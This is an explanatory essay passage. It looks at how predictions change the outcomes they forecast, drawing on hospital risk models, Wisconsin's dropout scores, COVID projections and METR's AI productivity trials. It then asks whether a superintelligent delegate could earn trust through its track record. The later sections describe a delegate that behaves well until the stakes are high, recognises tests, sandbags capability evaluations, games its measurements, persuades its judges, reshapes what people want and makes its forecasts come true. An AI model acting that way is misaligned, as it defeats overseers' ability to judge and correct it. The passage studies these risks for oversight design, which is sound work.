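| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The AUC is a common measure of how well a model separates patients who will have an outcome from those who won't. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a more favorable prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The AUC rises because the patients with the less favorable predictions now do even worse. The Brier score also improves. A hospital that monitored only these two numbers would conclude that the model was working better, although 20 more patients had died.

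A calibration check would show a problem here, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. But the usual response to poor calibration is to retrain. The new model would predict 20%, its Brier score would improve to 0.20, and the hospital would go on withholding radiotherapy from the patients it helps. The model would then be stable, and new records could not reveal the mistake because they would contain no treated patients with fast-growing tumours.

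*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar risk with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival, and the model predicts less than 10% for people who have had stem-cell transplants. Their survival may worsen because they no longer get ECMO, and the hospital won't find out if the technology later improves enough to help them.

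A prediction can prevent doctors from learning whether it was right even if it changes no outcome. Doctors may withdraw treatment because a model predicts death, when the patient would have died anyway. The prediction was right, but the death is no evidence for it. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls such prophecies "operative" to distinguish them from those that change the outcome. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and using cases in which doctors treated patients despite a poor prognosis. This would help if there are enough such cases, though doctors may have made these exceptions for patients who seemed stronger than their records suggested.

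Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out when a change in AUC indicates harm. They assume that the model divides patients into two groups, that the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, and that the mix of patients stays the same.

| Whom the hospital now treats | Whom it treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
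| Patients with a good predicted outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the top row. The hospital changed treatment only for patients with the worse outlook, so the gap between the groups could grow only if those patients did worse. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose even when treatment effects were moderate, sometimes by more than 0.1. The conditions for harm do not depend on a model's accuracy on old records, so high accuracy on those records does not protect against harm.

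The bottom row includes a common use of risk models. Suppose 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have heart attacks without treatment. Doctors give the high-risk patients a drug that halves their risk. The total falls from 40 heart attacks to 25, but the AUC also falls, from 0.66 to 0.56, because the two groups' risks are now closer. If a hospital withdrew the model because its accuracy fell, patients would lose this benefit.

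The paper's other main result is about calibration. Before a hospital uses a calibrated model, the prediction for each group equals the group's survival rate under the old treatment. If the model is still calibrated afterwards, the prediction also equals the survival rate under the new treatment, so the two rates are the same. Either the model didn't change the group's treatment, or the treatment makes no difference to its survival. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model that stays calibrated in this way is useless for choosing treatments.

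This result applies to the same model before and after use. Retraining can restore calibration after a change, as it did in the radiotherapy example, so a hospital needs to know which version of the model it is checking.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore propose that hospitals measure changes in treatment and in patients' outcomes. The best test is a cluster randomised trial, in which researchers randomly choose which doctors or other caregivers get the model and compare their patients' outcomes. Comparing a hospital before and after it adopts a model is less reliable, because other things may also have changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the AUC table only for reviewing models that hospitals have already adopted without a proper test.

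They also suggest building models that predict outcomes under each treatment. In the radiotherapy example, such a model would predict 60% survival for patients with slow-growing tumours, with or without treatment. For patients with fast-growing tumours, it would predict 40% survival with treatment and 20% without. The hospital could then treat only the fast-growing tumours, sparing 100 patients the side effects and still having 100 survivors, as many as when it treated everyone. To build this model, researchers would need a large randomised trial with detailed information about patients, or records with no hidden common causes of treatment and survival.

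### Accurate scores in Wisconsin's schools

A prediction can also stay accurate because people make little effective use of it. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which estimated each middle-school pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time. Twice a year, schools received a list of their pupils with a colour beside each name, according to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023). Green meant low risk, yellow moderate and red high.

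In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) used nearly a decade of data from the system to study whether it helped pupils graduate. They used a regression-discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off. Comparing all pupils marked red with all those marked yellow would have been misleading, because the red group had a lower chance of graduating to begin with.

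Suppose pupils with a score below 80% get a red mark. A pupil with 79.9% and another with 80.1% are almost alike, but their teachers see different colours. If graduation rates jump at the cut-off, the colour is the likely cause. Pupils near the line get their colour almost at random, provided nobody can adjust the scores to push particular pupils across it.

The scores sorted pupils accurately by their risk of dropping out, but the researchers could not establish that the system had raised graduation rates. Their results were compatible with either a modest increase or none.

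Small gains are hard to detect with this design because it uses only pupils near a cut-off. If 80% of them would graduate anyway, we can calculate using the sample-size formula from the hurricane example that detecting a gain of two percentage points would take about 6,300 pupils on each side. The design also measures only the effect of a worse colour on pupils near the cut-off. It doesn't show whether the system helped pupils far below the cut-off, or whether the lists led teachers to pay more attention to everyone.

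The state's education department said the predictions could lead to critical interventions. However, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that schools had no guidelines on how to act on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response. It is therefore impossible to tell from the data whether schools mostly ignored the lists or tried interventions that failed.

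If schools had helped most of the pupils marked red to graduate, the predictions would have looked too pessimistic. The system's accuracy is therefore no evidence that it was useful, and may be a sign that it changed little.

Perdomo and colleagues also questioned whether the state needed individual scores. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that in highly segregated Wisconsin, data about whole schools or districts could predict just as reliably which pupils were likely to drop out. The state could then direct help to the schools those pupils attend. He and his colleagues argue that individual scores may be unnecessary even if they are highly accurate and effective help exists, because inequality between pupils' surroundings explains so much of who drops out.

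*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) reaches a related conclusion with a mathematical model of programmes that look for people in need. In the model, increasing how many people a programme can screen does more good than improving its predictions, unless they explain almost none or almost all of the differences in outcomes. A state that already has a fairly good predictive model might therefore do better to hire more counsellors.

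Early-warning systems may still help elsewhere. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites experimental evidence that they can reduce chronic absence and course failure, both proxies for graduation.

### Warnings that people act on

A warning about an epidemic can look wrong because people acted on it, like the flood forecast that scored badly because everyone left the town. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which began in December 2020, projected what would happen under stated assumptions. In most rounds it made four scenarios by combining two possibilities for each of two uncertain factors, such as vaccination and the spread of a new variant. Between four and nine teams projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths for 12 to 52 weeks. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) assessed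 the 14 rounds released between February 2021 and November 2022.

A projection could miss because its assumptions didn't come true or because the models were wrong. To judge the models, Howerton and colleagues tried to keep only the projections whose assumptions were close to reality:

1. They dropped every week after an unexpected variant came to account for at least half of US infections. This removed 79 of 400 projection weeks.
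2. For the remaining weeks, they compared the scenarios with what later became known about vaccination and the variants, and kept the closest one or two.
3. They scored the projections that were left, which covered 292 combinations of scenario and week, or 31% of the total.

On these, the hub's combined projections had errors 46% lower for cases, 39% lower for admissions and 58% lower for deaths than a simple rule that each would stay at its current level. Their ranges were still too narrow. Those that should have contained the outcome 95% of the time did so about 79% of the time, though a typical single model's ranges did so only about 40% of the time.

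If the models were sound and the researchers had picked the right scenarios, the projections for those scenarios should have scored better than the rest. They did so in only 24 of 42 comparisons. Howerton and colleagues take this as a sign that the projections were sometimes right for the wrong reasons.

This method can partly test the excuse that a warning failed because people heeded it. If people responded by getting vaccinated, the modellers can look at the scenario that assumed high vaccination. If that projection was also far too high, vaccination does not explain the error. But Howerton and colleagues lacked the data to check the assumptions about measures such as distancing, so they could not test the excuse for some of the most important ways people might have responded.

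In mid-2021 the hub correctly warned of a resurgence caused by the Delta variant, but its projections missed the timing and size. Howerton and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that vaccine protection faded unexpectedly fast and that people changed their behaviour when cases were low early that summer. They still consider the warning important, which is reasonable, since a hospital can prepare for a wave without knowing exactly how large it will be.

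For a government choosing a policy, the difference between two scenarios matters more than the accuracy of either. The hub's projections informed the decision to recommend new booster vaccines for a wide range of ages from September 2022. To check the projected benefit, researchers would need to know how many people would have fallen ill without that recommendation. Howerton and colleagues did not try to assess this. They suggest rerunning the models with corrected assumptions, which would test them better but would still leave that number unobserved.

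### Estimating a prediction's influence

Researchers can sometimes estimate and account for a prediction's effect on its outcome. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) proposed training a second model to predict the outcome from both the facts about a person and the prediction that person received. A bank could then estimate how an applicant would fare with a different score before adopting a new scoring model.

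Without this step, the bank's errors grow with the size of the change it makes. Suppose each additional point in the predicted chance of default raises the true chance by α points. If the bank fits a perfect model to data from the old scores and then switches to new ones, its average squared error rises by

α² × the average squared difference between the old and new scores.

If α is 0.3 and the new scores differ from the old by ten points, the scores' influence alone will make the model's forecasts off by three points.

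Estimating α can be impossible, even with unlimited data. Suppose the old model gave every low-income applicant a 30% chance of default, and 30% of them defaulted. Perhaps 30% would have defaulted whatever their score, or perhaps only 21% would have defaulted with a score of zero, and the higher interest that came with the 30% score caused the rest. The records fit both explanations because every low-income applicant received the same score.

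Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which the records can separate the two:

1. The predictions include some randomness, so similar people receive different scores.
2. The predictions fall into a few categories. People on either side of a cut-off are then almost alike but receive different predictions, as pupils did in Wisconsin.
3. The model is more complicated than the real relationship between people's characteristics and their outcomes. If the true risk of default falls smoothly with income while the scores jump up and down, the jumps act as small accidental experiments.

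In each case the organisation must have recorded the predictions as well as the outcomes. The method also assumes that a prediction affects only the person it concerns, and that it changes the outcome without changing the facts the model relies on. The second assumption would fail if a bank's applicants learned how the model worked and rearranged their finances to get a better score. A cut-off gives reliable evidence only about people near it, so estimates for everyone else depend on how well the second model extrapolates.

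Even a good estimate of this kind only compares one set of predictions with another. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the 2020 framework doesn't include the case in which an organisation uses no model, so the framework can't define the effect of introducing one. A bank that has scored every applicant for 20 years may learn from its records how borrowers respond to higher and lower scores. To find out whether borrowers would be better off without scores, the bank would need results from branches that didn't use them.

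## Whether a superintelligent delegate could earn trust by its results

A bank can compare branches with and without credit scores only if some branches agree not to use them. Researchers who tried to measure how much AI helps software developers have already run into this problem, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial from February to June 2025 in which sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a random draw decided whether the developer could use AI tools. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards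 believed it had cut it by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI.

These developers were wrong about their own work in projects they knew well. Someone who finishes a task in three hours with AI has to guess how long it would have taken without AI. Randomisation let the researchers estimate the average difference, which no developer could work out from experience.

METR started a larger study in August 2025, with newer AI tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the study's data were unreliable, mainly because more developers were declining to take part, as they did not want to work without AI. Those who joined could choose which tasks to submit, and METR (2026) reports that 30% to 50% of them were withholding some tasks for the same reason.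 METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

| | Developers | Effect of AI on working time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, original developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The withheld tasks could greatly change the measured time savings. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI would save one hour on each of five tasks and eight hours on each of the other five. If she submits all ten, a large enough study will find that AI saves 45% of her time. If she withholds the five with the larger savings because she would hate to do them by hand, it will find 10%. One participant admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours and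 that would otherwise take 20.

METR therefore thinks AI probably helped more than its figures suggest. That may be right, but the developers' refusal is weak evidence for it. They refused because they expected AI to save them a lot of time, and the developers in the first trial believed the same while AI was slowing them down.

As people come to depend on a system, researchers lose their comparison group of people working without it, starting with the heaviest users. Those who stay may be out of practice. One developer likened working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. Their results show how people work after losing the system, which may be worse than how they would have worked if they had never had it.

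METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids these refusals because nobody had to work without AI. Each person used one of two AI models, assigned at random, to speed up the same piece of software for training AI models. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. But the pilot only compares the two models, so it would not reveal a weakness they share.

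There may be nothing to compare a whole company with. METR also investigated how much AI is speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and judged that AI is probably responsible for most of the acceleration. The investigators had unusual access to the company, but they could not observe how the same research would have gone without AI.

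### Forecasters whom anyone can score

AI forecasters are much easier to assess. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which people and AI systems answer the same questions, such as how much oil will cost on a certain date. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best AI forecasters with a team of ten professionals. A negative score means the professionals did better.

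| Tournament | AI team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is tiny. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

Other comparisons give similar results. An AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically level with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute had last collected superforecasters'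 predictions in 2024, so it had to extrapolate their current performance. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result in *Not So Fast*. It says that AI has not equalled them in its client work, though it admits that the sample is small. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks AI is now close to the best human forecasters, after writing a year earlier that it could not compete with them.

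Good Judgment and its critics can settle much of this argument by asking both sides the same new questions and waiting for the outcomes. Human forecasters now use AI for their research, so unaided forecasters may become scarce here too, but researchers could still score the AI's forecasts against what happened. They can also test the AI on past questions, as meteorologists do with hindcasts, and repeat the test with different instructions.

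A forecaster's record is less informative about questions that involve a choice. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how the chance of a stock market crash would change if a certain party won an election. The systems have probably improved since, but the institute's experts would not guess whether they matched the average smart human.

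The institute is now studying such questions with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game as often as they like, change one decision and play on, so they can see what happens under both choices. Nobody can do this with a real election. These experiments should show whether an AI can tell what a decision causes from what merely accompanies it, but they can't show whether an AI that understands Freeciv also understands a real economy.

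### What a record without failures can show

Now suppose people have given authority to a superintelligent delegate, and it has made n decisions without a disaster. If the chance of disaster is p each time, and the decisions are independent, the chance of such a record is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Statisticians find an upper limit for p by asking how large it could be before a clean record became unlikely, usually meaning less than 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

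p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 decisions without a disaster, the 95% upper confidence limit on the disaster rate is 0.1% per decision. At that rate, the chance of at least one disaster in the next 3,000 decisions is 95%. The true rate may be far lower, but someone who began by considering every possible rate equally likely would still put the chance of a disaster in the next 3,000 decisions at about one half. People could be more confident if they had a good reason to think the rate was very low, but they would have to get that reason from something other than the record.

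Large decisions make it even harder for the delegate to earn trust by its results, because there are fewer of them. If a government lets the delegate spend $100 billion and nothing goes badly wrong, the government still has only one result to judge by.

| Size of each decision | Number of decisions | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 100,000 | 0.003% |
| $100 million | 1,000 | 0.3% |
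| $10 billion | 10 | 26% |
| $100 billion | 1 | 95% |

(The last two figures come from the exact formula, since 3/n is accurate only when n is large.)

The 0.003% cannot be applied to the larger decisions, because the calculation is valid only if conditions stay the same. A delegate that buys office furniture well has not shown that it can redesign a pension system. Present AI systems can do well on one task and badly on another that looks similar. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on many tasks. On one complex task beyond the AI's abilities, however, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to find the correct solution. A delegate that finds actions nobody has tried would make the problem of overlap worse, because there are no past results for those actions.

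The decisions may not be independent either. A million copies of one AI system could make a million decisions a day, but if they share a mistaken belief, they will all act on it. Let ρ be the correlation between the results of any two decisions. For estimating the average result, n decisions are worth only

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. If ρ is 0.1, a thousand decisions are worth 9.9, and a million are worth 10. The correlation between results in different towns might be much lower than that, but people would need varied conditions to measure it. If the shared mistake matters only in a financial crisis, every decision made before the crisis will look fine.

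Forecasters can recover from their failures. A weather service that misses a storm can examine the error, retrain its model and issue another forecast the next morning. People might be unable to correct a delegate's worst errors, for example because it had released a dangerous organism or because nobody could take its authority away. In that case, they could not learn how often it makes such errors without suffering the harm.

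### A delegate that knows people are scoring it

A capable delegate may know that people will use its small decisions to judge whether to trust it with large ones. If its goals differ from theirs, it has a reason to behave well until it has enough authority to achieve its own. Testing a tornado forecaster does not raise this problem, because the test does not affect the tornado.

Suppose people consider three possibilities before the trial begins.

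| Kind of delegate | Probability before | Chance of 1,000 good results | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 60% | 100% | 86% |
| Careless, failing 1% of the time | 30% | 0.004% | Almost 0 |
| Behaves well until the stakes are high | 10% | 100% | 14% |

The 1,000 good results practically rule out a careless delegate. They don't distinguish a trustworthy delegate from a patient one, because both would have produced them. The probability of a patient delegate has risen from 10% to 14%, so people should now be more worried about one than they were at the start. Another million good results would leave that probability at 14%.

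Hiding the tests would help if the delegate couldn't recognise them. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. Researchers had discovered that the cars polluted more on the road by measuring their emissions there. AI systems can already recognise tests to some extent. Konrad and colleagues cite a study of how well the AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, it would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Another study they cite found that people can prompt or train language models to do badly on purpose when tested for dangerous abilities.

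Neither finding shows that a superintelligence would deceive its examiners. But a test that depends on fooling the delegate gets less reliable as the delegate gets more capable. Convincing tests of the most important decisions are also hard to stage, since a government can fake an invoice more easily than an army for the delegate to command.

### Changing the measurements, and what people want

A delegate can also improve its record by influencing how people measure its results. If a city judges the delegate by reported crime, the delegate could lower the number by reducing crime or by making crimes harder to report. Heart drugs that suppressed extra beats showed that a measurement can improve while the outcome gets worse. That mismatch was unintended, but a delegate that gains authority from good numbers would have a reason to look for measurements it could improve.

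Asking people whether they are satisfied doesn't solve this, because their approval can rise with the model's ability to persuade. Konrad and colleagues cite evidence that training language models on human approval can make the models' wrong answers to complex questions more convincing to human judges.

Over a longer period, the delegate could change what people want. In a city whose residents value quiet streets and local shops, the delegate might replace the shops with cheap drone deliveries. After ten years, the residents might be used to the noise and like the convenience. They might then rate the delegate nine out of ten, even though they would have rated it four by the values they held at the start.

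It isn't obvious which rating should count. People often change their minds for good reasons, such as trying something new and liking it. They can also change because someone set out to change their minds, or because what they used to want is no longer available. A similar city without the delegate, if there was one, could show how tastes would have changed anyway, but not which tastes are better.

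### The case for trusting results

Despite these difficulties, it can be reasonable to trust a system without understanding it. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has long relied on treatments it can't explain, often rightly. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is still uncertain. Other treatments, such as the anti-arrhythmic drugs, had a convincing explanation but failed in trials. Patients should usually choose a proven treatment over one that is only well explained.

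In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek made a more general argument about computer simulations too complex for any person to follow. Their view, computational reliabilism, is that a person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that usually gives correct results. They list four sources of evidence that a process is reliable, all of which a person can have without following the calculation: checks that the program does what its designers intended and matches observations, agreement between different models, a history of successes and failures, and the judgement of experts.

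Societies treat human experts in much the same way. As Konrad and colleagues point out, a hospital does not need a theory of a surgeon's mind before it lets her operate. It examines her, supervises her early work, monitors her patients and can withdraw her licence. They propose that AI systems should meet six conditions, each for a specific use:

1. The use falls within a defined domain.
2. Someone independent can check the outputs.
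3. Someone monitors performance after release.
4. A named person or organisation is responsible.
5. People affected by a decision can appeal.
6. There are rules, set in advance, for withdrawing the system.

A high score on one condition can't make up for failing another, so an accurate system without an appeals process would not qualify to decide who gets a loan.

In some cases the results could be so clear that nobody would ask for a trial. Rabies is almost always fatal once symptoms appear. If a delegate invented a treatment and 20 patients with symptoms recovered, doctors would have little doubt that the treatment had saved them, because they know what would have happened without it. Refusing help from such a delegate would also harm people, though nobody could identify most of them.

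This argument supports using particular results more strongly than it supports giving the delegate general authority. The 20 recoveries would show that the delegate understands rabies, but not how it would use an army. Unlike aspirin, a delegate could choose its cases and behave differently when watched. Its decisions are also harder to score. Drug trials include a group that does not receive the drug, and a simulation is reliable if its results are usually correct, but nobody can count how many of a delegate's decisions were correct without knowing how the alternatives would have turned out. The surgeon's human colleagues can judge her work, and she can't stop the hospital from taking away her licence. People might be unable to judge a superintelligent delegate's work or take away its authority.

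### Is checking easier than producing?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, is more hopeful because he thinks checking a piece of work is usually easier than producing it. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 takes some effort, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying 89 by 97. If the same is true of most work, people could have AI systems design safer AI systems, check the designs themselves, and use only the good ones. They would not have to rely on the delegate's past results, because they would inspect each proposal before acting on it.

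John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, disagrees about how often checking is easy. He thinks that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, he would usually find a flaw he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. A chair may seem comfortable in the shop but give its owner a sore neck months later. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that customers don't know to look for. He expects that people who delegate AI safety research will similarly get work that passes every check they thought of but fails in some other way. A single failure would be enough to cause disaster if it involved a property that was both essential and hard to check.

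Wentworth's chair example also supports Christiano's view to some extent. Most people could not build a better chair, so they gain by buying it even if they miss some faults. Whether delegation is wise depends partly on how much harm the unnoticed faults can do, and a sore neck is a minor harm.

The factors of 8,633 are easy to check because checking them involves no comparison with alternatives. A delegate that recommends a pension reform claims that the reform would turn out better than the other options. People can check the arithmetic and the legal drafting, but to check that claim they have to compare several futures, at most one of which will happen.

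Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that a good record with weaker systems would not be enough to establish trust. In his view, people will at some point operate a system that could kill everyone, and they have to get its aims right on what he calls the first critical try. Scientists normally solve hard problems by making mistakes and correcting them, but a mistake here could leave no one alive to correct it. Everything they had learned before then would come from systems that lacked this power.

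Christiano accepts that some failures could be impossible to undo, but he thinks that before anyone builds a system that could easily overpower humanity, slightly weaker ones will already have caused visible trouble or greatly advanced safety research. People would then have evidence from systems almost as capable as the dangerous one.

The disagreement is partly about whether behaviour changes smoothly with capability. If a system twice as capable makes the same kinds of mistakes slightly more or less often, results from weaker systems are a useful guide. But a system that had the goal of gaining power might not try to take it until the attempt was likely to succeed. A small improvement in capability could then change its behaviour suddenly, and the earlier record would not show at what level of capability this would happen.

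### How good a delegate has to be

People often delegate to imperfect agents. Investors use advisers who charge more than they would like, and patients use doctors who give them less time than they would like. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) works out when this makes sense. It considers how accurate the delegate's beliefs are, how closely its values match those of the person delegating, and its reach, meaning which opportunities it can find or create.

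Someone who would let the delegate make any decision whatever needs a great deal of confidence. Even if their values are identical, she must be willing to defer to its expectations about everything. For any quantity X and any number t,

E[X | the delegate expects X to be at least t] ≥ t,

where E is her own expectation. When their values may differ, learning exactly what the delegate believes and wants must bring her round to its preferences between any two actions. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that such universal delegation requires nearly perfect alignment.

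The requirements are much lower for a single kind of decision. In one example, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 points, each equally likely, or leave it shut and get nothing. Bob can look into another box first, which lets him rule out one of the three numbers. But he values opening the box either 4 points more than Alice does or 3 points less, with equal probability. The table adds two versions in which his values are closer to hers.

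| Who decides | Alice's average result |
|---|---|
| Alice | 2.00 |
| Bob, with the same values as Alice | 2.33 |
| Bob, valuing an open box half a point more or less | 2.33 |
| Bob, valuing an open box 4 points more or 3 less | 1.92 |

A small difference in values does Alice no harm, because Bob still makes the same choices. The harm from the larger difference slightly outweighs the benefit of his extra knowledge, so she does better by deciding for herself.

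Reach can outweigh a difference in values. In another example, Alice and Bob think alike and want the same things, but Alice has access to three kinds of box, while Bob has access to those three and two better ones. If each kind is equally likely to come up, Alice averages 0.67 points a box and Bob averages 1.90. Bob could keep one point from every box and Alice would still gain by letting him choose. A superintelligence might have enormous reach, which is much of the reason for wanting one. Herrmann and colleagues add that greater reach can bring much worse options.

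Alice can calculate all this because she knows what might be in the boxes and how Bob's values might differ from hers. People dealing with a superintelligence would have to estimate both. If they face the same low-stakes choice many times, they can sometimes delegate, sometimes decide for themselves, and see which works better. Herrmann and colleagues say that this trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

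### Small grants of authority

One cautious plan is to start with decisions that people can reverse, and extend the delegate's authority only if the results are good. Suppose a country has 100 similar health districts. It lets the delegate manage purchasing in 50 of them, chosen at random, while officials manage it in the rest. After some years it compares patients' health in the two groups. By the sample-size formula from the hurricane example, this comparison would probably detect a difference of a little over half a standard deviation between districts, but would often miss a smaller one.

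Besides providing a comparison, the officials in the other 50 districts would know how to run the system without the delegate if it failed. This matters because a grant of authority is reversible only while someone can take the work back.

METR's second study suggests how this arrangement might fail. If the delegate seems to do well, patients in the other districts will demand it, good officials will leave for more interesting jobs, and those who stay will copy its methods. The country could pay officials more and rotate them through all the districts to keep their skills up. It would have to keep doing this for years while believing, perhaps correctly, that the delegate was better.

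Other limits are harder to overcome with money. A country has only one currency and one foreign policy, so it can't assign half of either to the delegate. Even if the country increased the delegate's authority tenfold at each step, it would need six steps to get from decisions worth $1 million to decisions worth $1 trillion. If each step took five years to assess, that would take 30 years, and other countries might not wait. A delegate that was waiting for more authority before acting against the country would also pass all the early steps.

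The plan is still useful. It would expose a careless delegate while people could still recover from its mistakes, and they would benefit from its work along the way. They could also stop permanently at a step where they could survive the worst failure.

### Publishing a forecast with each decision

People could require the delegate to forecast the results of each action before taking it, and then score those forecasts against what happened. If the delegate forecast lower hospital bills and they rose instead, it would have shown that it did not understand what it was doing.

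A good forecasting score would show that the delegate can predict its results, but not that it chooses well. The delegate could correctly forecast that 60% of its projects would succeed after rejecting an approach that would have succeeded 90% of the time.

The delegate can also use its authority to make its forecasts come true. If it forecasts 5% unemployment and then finds it could lower the rate to 4%, it would score better by stopping at 5%. People could weaken this incentive by rewarding good results as well as accuracy, but then they would again have to specify in advance everything they wanted.

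Requiring the delegate to publish forecasts would be most useful for side effects. If it had to forecast how many people would lose their jobs, or how easily officials could reverse the policy, it could not later claim that nobody had cared about those things. A delegate that intended to seize control would have to either admit it or publish a false forecast. But people might not discover that the forecast was false until they could no longer respond.

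### A system that only predicts

People could also withhold authority and only ask the system questions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed such systems, called oracles, in *Superintelligence* (2014). In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a version called Scientist AI. It would form theories to explain what it observed and use them to give the probability that a statement is true. It would have no goals of its own, and they hope it would have no reason to deceive anyone.

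People could ask a superintelligent system thousands of questions about things its answers don't affect, such as chemical reactions or the orbits of asteroids, and score every answer, much as they can score weather forecasts. A very good record would give them some reason to believe its answers to similar questions they hadn't yet checked.

The difficulty returns when officials ask the oracle what to do, because they can score only the forecast for the policy they adopt. Hiding the oracle's answers some of the time, as the counterfactual oracle design does, would not change that. If a government always adopts the policy with the best forecast, it has in effect made the oracle its delegate, even though officials still sign the orders. They could refuse an order that seemed monstrous, but they would be less able to notice that a reasonable-looking policy was worse than one they had rejected.

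Bengio and colleagues also suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail for other AI systems. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action causes serious harm, and block the action if the estimate was too high. Suppose it reviews 1,000 proposals, allows 950 and blocks 50. People can compare its forecasts for the 950 with the number that caused harm, but they can't observe how many of the 50 would have done so, just as a court can't observe whether a jailed defendant would have come back for trial.

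For people who mainly want to avoid harm, it is more important to check the actions a guardrail allows than the ones it blocks, because a wrongly allowed action causes damage, which they may see, while a wrongly blocked one deprives them of a benefit. But that benefit could be large. If the guardrail estimates that an untried combination of drugs has a 3% chance of causing serious harm, and the hospital's limit is 1%, no patient will receive it. The hospital will never learn whether the estimate was right or how many patients the combination would have saved.
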